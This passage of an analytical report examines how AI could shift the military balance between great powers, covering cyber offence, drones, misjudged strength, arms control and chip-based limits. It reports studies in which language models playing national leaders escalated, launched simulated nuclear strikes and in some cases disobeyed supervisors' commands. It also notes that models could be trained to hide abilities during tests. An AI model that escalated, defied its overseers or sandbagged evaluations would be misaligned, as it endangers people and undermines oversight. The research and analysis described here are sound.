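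Governments at war usually want more precise effects from cyberattacks than criminals do. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of the strategic effects people expected. He thinks a shortage of human experts has been the biggest limit, and that AI will ease it. If so, the past twenty years are a poor guide to what cyberattacks could do in a great-power war. The attacks of 2026 are not much better, since stealing passwords from badly protected devices does not show that an attacker could shut down a well-defended military network.

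### Drones and the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine fits the land model quite well. In September 2022, Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly held Russian line near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres within weeks. Russia then called up 300,000 reservists and built deep belts of trenches and minefields. Ukraine also raised new brigades and received Western tanks, but its 2023 offensive in the south failed to break through. Both armies had grown, and the Russian line had far fewer gaps. In August 2024, Ukraine surprised Russia by attacking the Kursk region, where the border was lightly defended.

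Other things changed as well, so this isn't a clean test. Minefields and Russian attack helicopters did a lot of damage in 2023, and drones became much more common. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) describes "drone-dominated battlefields" that are already changing combat and giving commanders less time to decide.

Drones seem to have made it harder for either army to gather a large force near the front, since the other side can see it and attack it on the way. In the land model, this corresponds to reducing the maximum number of troops that can fit at one point. If that maximum falls from one unit to half a unit, and each army has two units, only 0.4 units get through instead of 1.2. Attackers have adapted by sending small groups of soldiers between defensive positions. This works partly because armies that rely on drones often keep few soldiers in the front line, which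 opens new gaps.

Long-range attacks have followed the missile pattern instead. By 2025, Russia sometimes launched hundreds of drones at Ukrainian cities in a single night. Even if the defenders shoot down nine in ten, more get through as Russia launches more, unless the defence improves faster than the attack. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, lists cheaper, more precise deep strikes and much wider access to battlefield information among the trends changing modern war.

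Equal growth in military strength can make territory harder to conquer and cities easier to damage in the same war. This should make invasions easier to deter, but it would also help a government that wants to punish or coerce its neighbour without taking land.

### RAND's four competitions

Most of this evidence concerns one kind of fighting at a time. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, January 2026) divides war into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The first three each affect the balance between attack and defence, though none is simply a contest between the two.

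ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* reports that the RAND team uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era in which a force's strength equals its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. In one example, 300 autonomous fighters are nine times as lethal as the 950 cheaper drones they face. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. A crewed Chinese J-20 jet costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. A side could therefore buy three times as many robotic fighters as J-20s for about 64% of the cost, which would just offset a ninefold advantage in quality.

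The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy aircraft. If the aircraft fought separate duels instead, strength would grow only in proportion to numbers, and the 300 fighters would win easily. Real air combat is somewhere in between, so numbers probably matter a great deal, though less than in the example.

Large numbers of cheap drones could help either side. An attacker can use them to overwhelm a target, while a defender can use them to cover a front it could never fill with soldiers. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning, the attacker should benefit until the defender has enough drones to cover nearly everything.

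The RAND team expects AI to help the hider at least as much as the finder. It describes "fog of war machines", systems that would coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops while satellites are not overhead. Better hiding favours defence for nuclear forces, but on land it may help the attacker more. In the model, an attacker with two units gets 1.2 units through only because the defender does not know where it will strike. If the defender could see the attack coming and move two units to the same two points, nothing would get through. AI that makes surprise easier could therefore undo some of the protection that larger armies give, even on a battlefield full of sensors.

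The RAND team expects armed forces to keep something like mission command, in which senior commanders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, and this remains true even as AI makes both more capable. The team's expectation is little help in judging whether attackers or defenders gain, but it suggests that an army with poorly trained local commanders could not make up for them with one brilliant AI at headquarters.

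The RAND team is more optimistic about cyber defence. AI could write software with fewer flaws, which would reduce N, the number of flaws in the software model. With 10 flaws and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws. With two flaws it has 0.5, and with one it has none. The defender therefore needs far less effort to reach safety when there are fewer flaws. However, old software would remain in use for years, especially in weapons and power plants. The AI systems that defenders rely on could also have flaws, and an attacker who took over a network's AI security monitor might gain access to the whole network.

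Burdette and his colleagues conclude that the US military should use AI to exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience, which may require big changes in how it operates. They call their assessment preliminary, and much of it rests on models rather than evidence from wars.

### Whether a strong defence keeps the peace

Kempkey and colleagues argue that whether faster competition in military AI makes great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Scholars have long made similar arguments. Jervis argued in his article on the security dilemma that when attack is easy, states feel more threatened by one another and are more inclined to attack to remove a threat. When defence is easy, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours as much.

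Stephen Van Evera gave more reasons why easy conquest makes war more likely in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998). It tempts ambitious states to expand, and peaceful states may expand too because they want borders they can defend. Temporary advantages matter more, so governments have more reason to attack before they lose them. Governments also keep more secrets and negotiate less, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

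These arguments suggest that two equal states with strong defences should be much safer than two equal states with weak ones. But this holds only if leaders know that the defence is strong. Before the First World War, European governments underestimated how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe list several wars that governments expected to win quickly but that became wars of attrition lasting years, including Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is another example. AI could make this mistake more common, because leaders would have to judge weapons that nobody has used in a major war.

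Some scholars also doubt that easy attack always makes war more likely. In a 1997 draft that Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, Fearon suggested that easy attack could make the results of war more extreme and so discourage cautious leaders. Suppose that a war between equals costs the loser a tenth of its territory when defence is strong and all of it when attack is strong. Each side's average result is the same in both cases, since the winner gains what the loser gives up, but a leader who fears ruin would be far less willing to risk the second kind of war. Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, has argued that an advantage for attackers in cyberspace can help defenders elsewhere. For example, a small country might use cyberattacks to disrupt an invading army's supplies.

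### Why a moderate advantage for attackers may be worst

Bressler and colleagues study both how often states fight and how well off they are. They find that states do best when defence is very strong, worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, and somewhat better than that when attack is very strong.

In the simplest version of the model, two identical states each have resources worth 1 a year and spend part of them on arms. In peacetime, each state keeps what it doesn't spend on arms and gets half of the disputed goods. The winner of a war takes all the disputed goods and the loser's territory and no longer needs an army, while the loser gets nothing from then on.

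The more a state spends on arms, the more it can gain by attacking, because victory would end that expense. Suppose the disputed goods are worth 0.2 a year, the loser's territory is worth 0.5 a year to the winner, and the war costs the winner 0.3 a year. Each state values next year at 90% of this year. If arms cost 0.1 a year, a state gains by attacking a peaceful rival only if its chance of victory is above about 73%. If arms cost 0.3 a year, the threshold falls to about 58%.

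As attack becomes easier, each state has to spend more on arms to deter the other, so even peace leaves them worse off. If attack becomes easy enough, deterrence fails and the states fight. Wars are most destructive when attack and defence are about evenly matched, because extra arms then do most to improve a state's chance of winning, and both sides spend heavily. When attack is much easier, striking first matters more than having a slightly bigger army, so states spend less. Wars also end sooner. A war takes ten military operations on average if each has a 10% chance of ending it, but only two if the chance is 50%.

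The historical examples are mostly wars of unification. Japan's warlords fought for more than a century until about 1600, when new technology and military organisation allowed one side to conquer the rest. China's Warring States period ended in 221 BC, after better siege methods helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years. In both cases a decisive war ended a long and costly rivalry.

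The second half of this result is hard to apply to nuclear powers. Even a quick American or Chinese victory would risk heavy losses if the loser could still destroy the winner's cities, and the benefit to the "average" state includes an even chance of being the one that disappears. The model also has only two states, so no ally can come to the loser's aid. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, partly because leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. The first half is more relevant. A moderate advantage for attackers could leave two equal states at peace but with very expensive armies and a growing temptation to end the expense by fighting.

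AI could take rivals through such a period even if it eventually favours defence. Suppose two equal states are both at x = 5 in the software model, where each has 2.5 flaws it can use against the other, and both expect to reach x = 10 within a few years. Each knows it will lose its ability to attack, which gives it a reason to attack now, but it also knows it will soon be safe if it waits. Whether a government attacks or waits depends on whether it thinks its rival will wait too, and on how much damage it could do with the flaws it has. Cyberattacks alone have not yet achieved enough to make a great-power war worth starting. The temptation would be more serious if they could disable much of the rival's army for a few days as a dispute over Taiwan reached a crisis.

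## Whether rivals can judge each other's strength in peacetime and in a crisis

Two equally strong states can still go to war if each thinks it is stronger. A balance deters an attack only if the potential attacker recognizes it, and a balance that depends on AI may be unusually hard to recognize.

Political scientists use the term mutual optimism for the danger that rivals will both overestimate their chances of winning a war. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are disputing something worth 1, but each puts its own chance of victory at 0.65. If each would lose 0.1 from the damage of war, each expects a net 0.55 from fighting and will refuse any smaller share. Those shares add up to more than 1, so no settlement satisfies both. If each put its chance at 0.55 instead, each would accept 0.45 or more, and an even split would keep the peace.

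A mistake that both sides share does not cause this problem. If both think A has a 0.65 chance of winning when the truth is 0.5, they can still settle on any division that gives A between 0.55 and 0.75. When war costs more, the two sides can disagree more about their chances and still settle. If war costs each side 0.25, two states that both expect to win with probability 0.65 will each accept 0.4, so they can still reach a deal. Nuclear powers can therefore be badly wrong about each other's conventional strength without fighting, as long as neither doubts the other's ability to retaliate.

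*War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions people blame for a war must also exist between states that stay at peace, because otherwise governments would recognise the dangerous cases and act differently. If that is right, nobody could predict a war just by comparing American and Chinese AI.

### Why AI strength is hard to count

Sarah Kreps points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that software, unlike missiles, can be copied, concealed or disclosed selectively. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are running a chatbot or searching for flaws in a rival's military networks. Private companies also do much of the most advanced work, on timetables that may not match their governments' plans, so a spy who knew everything about a rival's defence ministry could still miss the most important development.

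Tests of AI models only partly help rivals judge each other's strength. A model's score depends on who chooses the tests, as the conflicting results for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed, and on how much computing power the model can use. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore conclude that a model cannot do something that a government with a large data centre could get it to do.

Small differences in ability may also have large military effects. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that look attractive for several steps and then turn out to be traps. If the trap closes at the tenth step, an AI planner that can look nine steps ahead will walk into it, and one that can look ten steps ahead will not. A test could accurately score the two planners as nearly equal and still be misleading about how much the difference matters militarily.

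The leading AI laboratories keep stronger models than the ones they release. If a company holds a model back for six months while the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling at the pace METR has measured, the hidden model could complete tasks about three times as long as those completed by the best model outsiders can test.

Secrecy of this kind can produce mutual optimism even if nobody is boastful or careless. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each have a secret model that makes their forces twice as strong as a rival would estimate from their public models. If each compares its own secret strength with its rival's public strength, each will see a two-to-one advantage and a 0.67 chance of victory. With war costs of 0.1 each, no settlement would satisfy both. A sensible government would assume that its rival is hiding something too, but it would have to guess how much.

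AI could also make secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it might infer protected information from unprotected sources, or even approximate what ministers said in a private meeting. But a discovery made inside a small data centre might be almost impossible to detect from outside, so governments could know less about each other's weapons even as they learn more about each other's plans.

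Pruet and colleagues suggest two new measures of national strength: how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how quickly it could redirect its computing power in an emergency. Both would be more useful than another public benchmark, but they measure resources rather than what a military can do with them. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general they interviewed, says decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Pruet and colleagues fear that such confusion has created a "false stability", in which governments stay calm only because they don't yet know whether to worry.

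### When a rival might be arming in secret

A state that fears what a rival may be hiding can start a war even if the rival is hiding nothing. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from states' own military investments. Because the rival chooses whether to invest, the state may be able to deter it. If the state can see everything the rival does, the rival knows that a dangerous investment would provoke an attack, so it holds back and peace lasts. If the state cannot see, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength once it is too late to stop it. The state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

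Suppose two equally strong states, A and B, each hold half of some disputed goods worth 1 in total, and each would lose 0.1 in a war, whoever won. A secret programme would cost A 0.05 and raise its chance of victory to 0.9. B could then keep at most 0.2.

- If B can see the programme, it will attack at once, because it expects 0.4 from fighting now. A would end up with 0.35 instead of the 0.5 it already has, so it never starts the programme.
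- If B cannot see the programme, A is tempted to start it, because success would leave A with 0.75. B does better to attack whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A is arming.

In the second case, neither state can safely follow a fixed policy. If B never attacks, A will arm, and if B always attacks, A has no reason to arm. In the game's equilibrium, where neither state can gain by changing its behaviour, A arms a third of the time and B attacks five times in six. In two-thirds of those attacks, A was not arming. These figures are not a forecast, and B would never attack if war reduced each side's payoff by 0.25. But they show why a state may be unable to protect itself by not arming.

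Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the Iraq War. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the case is better evidence about attacks on weak states than about a war between the United States and China.

Rivals can see only part of an AI programme. A government would struggle to hide an enormous new data centre, but it could easily use an existing one for a secret military project. Rivals might then know that a breakthrough was possible without knowing whether anyone was trying to achieve it, which is close to the situation Debs and Monteiro fear.

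Uncertainty can also keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power is about to shift. Instead, they keep updating their estimates from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in earlier ones. AI makes states unsure whether a rival will ever become much stronger, which is a reason to hold off attacking. It also makes them unsure whether the rival has already begun a secret programme, which may be a reason to attack sooner.

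### The case for a faster, more visible race

Kreps compares the period before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's abilities, aims and limits, to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She prefers a faster race in which the main competitors can follow each other's progress to a slow one, which would prolong this uncertainty.

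Kreps also thinks AGI could steady relations between rivals. She sees it mainly as a prediction tool that could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade on domestic politics or the chance that a proxy war would spread. Governments and companies would build their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and present their results. Rivals that received similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

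The bargaining model supports this part of her argument, because in it shared forecasts can help even if they are wrong. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of victory at 0.65, and a forecasting system that both trust gives each a 0.5 chance. If each moves halfway towards the forecast, their estimates fall to 0.575. Each will then accept a share of 0.475 or more, so an even split becomes possible again.

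Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. But great-power wars are far too rare for forecasters to check their record on them, as they can many times a year with elections or prices. Rival governments would also give their systems different secret information. If each system had information only about its own side's hidden weapons, better forecasting could make each government more confident that it would win.

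Her argument assumes moderate transparency, in which rivals can follow each other's progress but companies keep their designs and training data secret. She suggests monitoring energy use, auditing hardware and tracking chips.

The assumption that rivals can judge each other's strength holds better for resources than for results. Governments can probably estimate the size of a rival's largest data centres, but they know much less about its unreleased models, and less still about its military uses of AI. American evaluators also have better access than Chinese ones, because they can download some of the best Chinese models, while the best American models can't be downloaded. Kreps admits that a state could lose an advantage by opening up while its rival stays secretive, and that China might see secrecy as useful for deception. She hopes states will become more open in small steps, because they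 all want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

Kreps's argument also conflicts with Debs and Monteiro's. In their account, transparency keeps the peace because a state that would otherwise arm holds back for fear of being attacked. Kreps wants states to keep racing in full view of each other. If B could see A approaching a decisive advantage, B would no longer doubt whether to attack. A visible race therefore seems safer if progress is gradual or the competitors stay close, and dangerous if one of them pulls away.

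The length of the murky period also matters. Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would make the period very long. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's prediction. If the murky period will be short, governments gain little by hurrying through it and lose time they could use to prepare.

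### Less time to decide in a crisis

A government that misjudges its rival may have months to discover the mistake in peacetime but only minutes in a crisis. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could influence a decision to fight. Automated defences could respond to an attack before anyone approved it, or leaders could rely on AI systems for predictions and recommendations.

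Automated defences are dangerous because machines can act and respond many times before a person understands the first exchange. Erskine and Miller cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which an autonomous underwater vehicle fails to recognise a warning shot. A human captain might turn back, but the machine could treat the shot as an attack and return fire. If the other side's vehicle were also automated, the two machines could start a battle that neither government wanted.

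AI advice leaves people in charge but can still mislead them. People tend to trust and follow a computer's recommendations, which is called automation bias. Suppose an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of days when no attack is coming. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If the chance is 1 in 100, as it might be in a severe crisis, half of the alarms are real. An official who remembers only that the system is "99% accurate" could badly overestimate the danger in either case, and might have no time to look for other evidence.

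Leaders could also receive conflicting advice. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often guard their independence, and Erskine and Miller expect them to develop separate AI systems. A president might have to choose between several confident assessments without understanding how any of the systems reached its conclusion.

AI could give leaders more time in a crisis by sorting through intelligence faster than analysts can, without getting tired when the crisis lasts for days. But this helps only if leaders use the extra time to think. If they expect the enemy to decide faster too, they may act sooner instead.

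### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied the advice AI might give by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiating trade agreements to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

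All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to the team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback.

Small changes in instructions can greatly change how much a language model escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran part of the same game with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they asked it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Making its answers less random reduced the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much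 less aggressive, a careless or hawkish official could probably make it more aggressive just as easily.

Newer AI models have not clearly solved the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, a risk that better reasoning did not remove.

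Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They could choose from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

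Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, such as a threat or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Three all-out nuclear attacks occurred, two of them because an accident turned a lesser attack or threat into a full one.

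The models also misjudged each other. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all those it played against the other two models, despite having more nuclear strength. In games with a deadline, it was far more aggressive and won 75%. In one of these, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude, in its written reasoning, took as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so he can't attribute the change to the deadline alone.

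Two other studies tested GPT-5.2 in very different situations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models for a single move in a game where launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers.

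| Study | What GPT-5.2 was doing | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leading a superpower through a long crisis | In 17% of its games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | In all of its games |
| Touchent | Making one move against a defenceless opponent | In 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommending one of five responses to a crisis | In under 2% of its answers |

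These percentages measure different things, because a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question offers only one. But the differences are still far too large to reflect a fixed attitude to nuclear war. The percentages depend heavily on what the designers asked for and rewarded.

A model's choices can also vary with the language it is used in and the country it advises. In Touchent's game, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched a weapon in 40% of English runs but in no Japanese runs. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

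Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts on crisis escalation. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and a non-nuclear response in others. An official who asked only once could mistake a nearly random answer for a considered judgement.

None of this shows how governments would behave. The models had no cities to lose and no voters or generals to answer to, and they often couldn't consult allies or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues did not give their questions to human experts, so they can't say whether people would have been more cautious or consistent. They do cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the 95% figure looks like a poor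 guide to human leaders. Payne replies that the historical record is short and may partly reflect luck.

The games are better evidence about the advice leaders might receive. They show that a model can seem restrained in one test and become aggressive when the deadline, wording or language changes. A defence ministry would therefore have to test the exact system it planned to use in many situations, rather than rely on a model's reputation for caution.

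### Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch

Governments have been much more willing to limit AI's role in nuclear launch decisions than in other military decisions. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of these decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some form of this commitment, all except Israel and North Korea.

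These pledges address the simplest danger, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They may also reassure rivals, although a government would find it hard to confirm that another state had kept its pledge. Some pledges cover more than the launch order. In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding declaration in Seoul calling for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. American policy uses similar language.

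Erskine and Miller doubt that keeping a human in the loop is enough. A president with ten minutes to decide could approve an AI system's recommendation without being able to check it and still formally be in control. The pledges also don't stop automated conventional forces from starting a battle that later turns nuclear. The pledges would offer more protection if governments also ensured leaders had time to question a warning and independent evidence to check it against.

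## Whether threats or agreements can keep the balance

If competition alone does not keep two rivals level, their governments can try to preserve the balance deliberately. They could threaten to sabotage any attempt to get ahead, or agree on limits and check that both sides respect them. Other proposals are meant to make a lead less dangerous if one state does gain it, either through a promise not to exploit it or by making each country less vulnerable to attack.

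### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence will sabotage the project rather than wait, because it may lose its independence if the rival controls the superintelligence, and everyone may be in danger if the rival doesn't. Since every government knows this, they argue, none will dare to try for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think rivals are already in this situation by default, and that governments should make it more stable.

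IAPS lists the forms sabotage could take, from least to most severe, on the assumption that China is trying to stop an American project:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. Covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
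6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country

China is far less likely to take the last steps than the first. In his IAPS article, Oscar Delaney gives rough odds for the whole argument. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence at 70%. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as described.

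The same numbers also imply a 17% chance that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down. The result could be anything from moving data centres underground to a major war. Even on this fairly sympathetic estimate, the threat leads to an open contest in two cases for every three in which it works.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the main objections that he and two RAND colleagues have raised. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war. AI also improves in many small steps, so there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the attack, so the threat of attack might make states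 hurry.

Segal's figures for computing power show how hard the first problem is. The United States would have to lose four-fifths of its capacity before China matched it. If China destroyed half of that capacity, the United States would still have two and a half times as much as China.

IAPS collects replies to these objections from MAIM's supporters and adds some of its own. An attacker may not need to destroy most of the chips, because it could insert malicious code into a training run. Even claiming to have done so might stop the victim from trusting its model with military work. Supporters also point out that threats can deter without a clear threshold. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. A state could also start with small attacks to show it was serious, which would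 leave time to negotiate.

The reply about malicious code is the stronger one. NATO can see a jet cross a border, but China might have only a disputed intelligence report about an American training run. Threats of small attacks also become more credible as sabotage gets cheaper and easier to deny, but a government then has reason to carry them out even when its rival's lead is quite small. Retaliation in kind might not discourage it either. Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own program in exchange for greater damage to its opponent's.

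Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, but MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to launch one. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia.

IAPS suggests that, to make MAIM safer, its supporters should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and security loose enough for rivals to see in. The leading state would have to leave its most valuable projects exposed on purpose, and persuade the private companies that own most of them to accept the risk.

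### Verified limits and the problem of inspection

Two rivals could instead agree not to pull ahead of each other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. They place it in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and are so widespread that an inspector checking for military use would also learn a great deal about everything else. An inspection thorough enough to rule out military use of an AI system could reveal its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it, whereas a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

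Nuclear inspectors have also had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can tell a banned AI model from a permitted one in this way. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, let alone two governments that distrust each other.

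Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, without limiting AI itself. They point out that governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two hard to confuse.

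Special chips, isolated networks or a cryptographic mark in every military system could distinguish military AI from civilian AI. A cartel of leading states and companies would set the rules, audit its members and sell military AI only to countries that complied. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms, for example, supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if member countries shut them out of their markets.

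The marks can prove that a system is military, but a member could cheat by leaving them off, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a system is civilian. Vaynman and Volpe accept that members would be tempted to cheat, and think a cartel is possible only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long, such an advantage would be small, and the rules don't expose companies' secrets. The first two conditions hold when AI progress is gradual and rivals stay close, but they fail when one state might suddenly gain a decisive lead, which is when an agreement would be most valuable.

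The cartel would not keep two states equal either, because both could mark every weapon honestly while one of them built far better ones. The cartel would mainly help rivals judge each other's strength.

### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a tamper-resistant processor that manufacturers would attach to each advanced AI chip. It could prove to other countries that the chip had followed agreed rules without revealing what the chip was working on, or it could stop the chip from running anything that broke them. If it worked, a state could let rivals check its AI without giving up its secrets. Vaynman and Volpe consider this conflict between inspection and secrecy nearly insurmountable.

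Aarne and Petrie suggest several "balance of power guarantees", which would stop any state from getting too far ahead. All of them have gaps.

| Guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cap the computing power, data or size of each model | Better algorithms would get more from the same resources |
| Cap each country's total data centre capacity | Algorithms would still improve, though governments could check this cap without special chips |
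| Cap what models can do | Developers could train models to hide abilities during tests, and a country with more chips could run more copies |
| Share the best models with rivals | The chips could hardly enforce sharing without a third party that everyone trusts |
| Let each side veto the other's training runs or switch off its chips | A veto on particular training runs would be hard to build |
| Develop all frontier AI in one joint project | Governments would have to give up their own programmes |

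The veto resembles MAIM, but a lagging state would use it to switch off chips instead of bombing them. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to use it often. Its main purpose would be to give the lagging state some leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

Rules built into chips could also ease the commitment problem. If each chip accepted new rules only when all or most members had signed them electronically, a state that became stronger could not escape the existing rules just by cancelling the agreement. It would have to make new chips without those rules, which could take years, giving its rivals time to respond. An agreement that relies only on inspections is weaker, because a government can expel the inspectors in a day.

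Testing a sample of the devices would work better against a secret project to train a powerful model than against the theft of a finished one. Suppose inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in every thousand, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. If a state had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance rises to over 99%. The inspectors would probably catch a secret training project, because it would need a large number of chips. But a thief might need only one altered device to copy a finished model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Aarne and Petrie also propose other safeguards, including cameras in factories, tracking of chips and help from intelligence agencies.

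Time may be a bigger obstacle. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that the technology might still need several years of development and that a great many existing chips lack it. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in three years.

The leader would also have to want an agreement. Aarne and Petrie call their own ideas radical and speculative, and they admit that these guarantees would require a state that expected to win the race to give up a great deal. They expect such a state to offer a narrower "sovereignty guarantee", in which it keeps its lead but promises not to build anything that would endanger its rivals, such as a defence that could defeat their nuclear weapons. A lagging state should hesitate to accept, because it may be too weak to object by the time someone invents a dangerous technology that the promise doesn't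 cover.

### A promise of restraint by the leader

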